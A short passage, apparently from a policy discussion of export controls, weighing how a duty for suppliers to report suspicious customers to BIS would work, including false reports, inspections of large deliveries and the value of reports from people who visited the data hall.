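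BIS would receive some reports about customers who had merely been awkward, and would have to be careful not to blacklist them. Suppliers might also stop asking to see inside boxes if doing so could lead to paperwork, so the reporting duty would work only if they were also required to inspect large deliveries. Even so, a few dozen reports a year from people who had visited the data hall would probably be more useful to a small agency than thousands of identical certificates.
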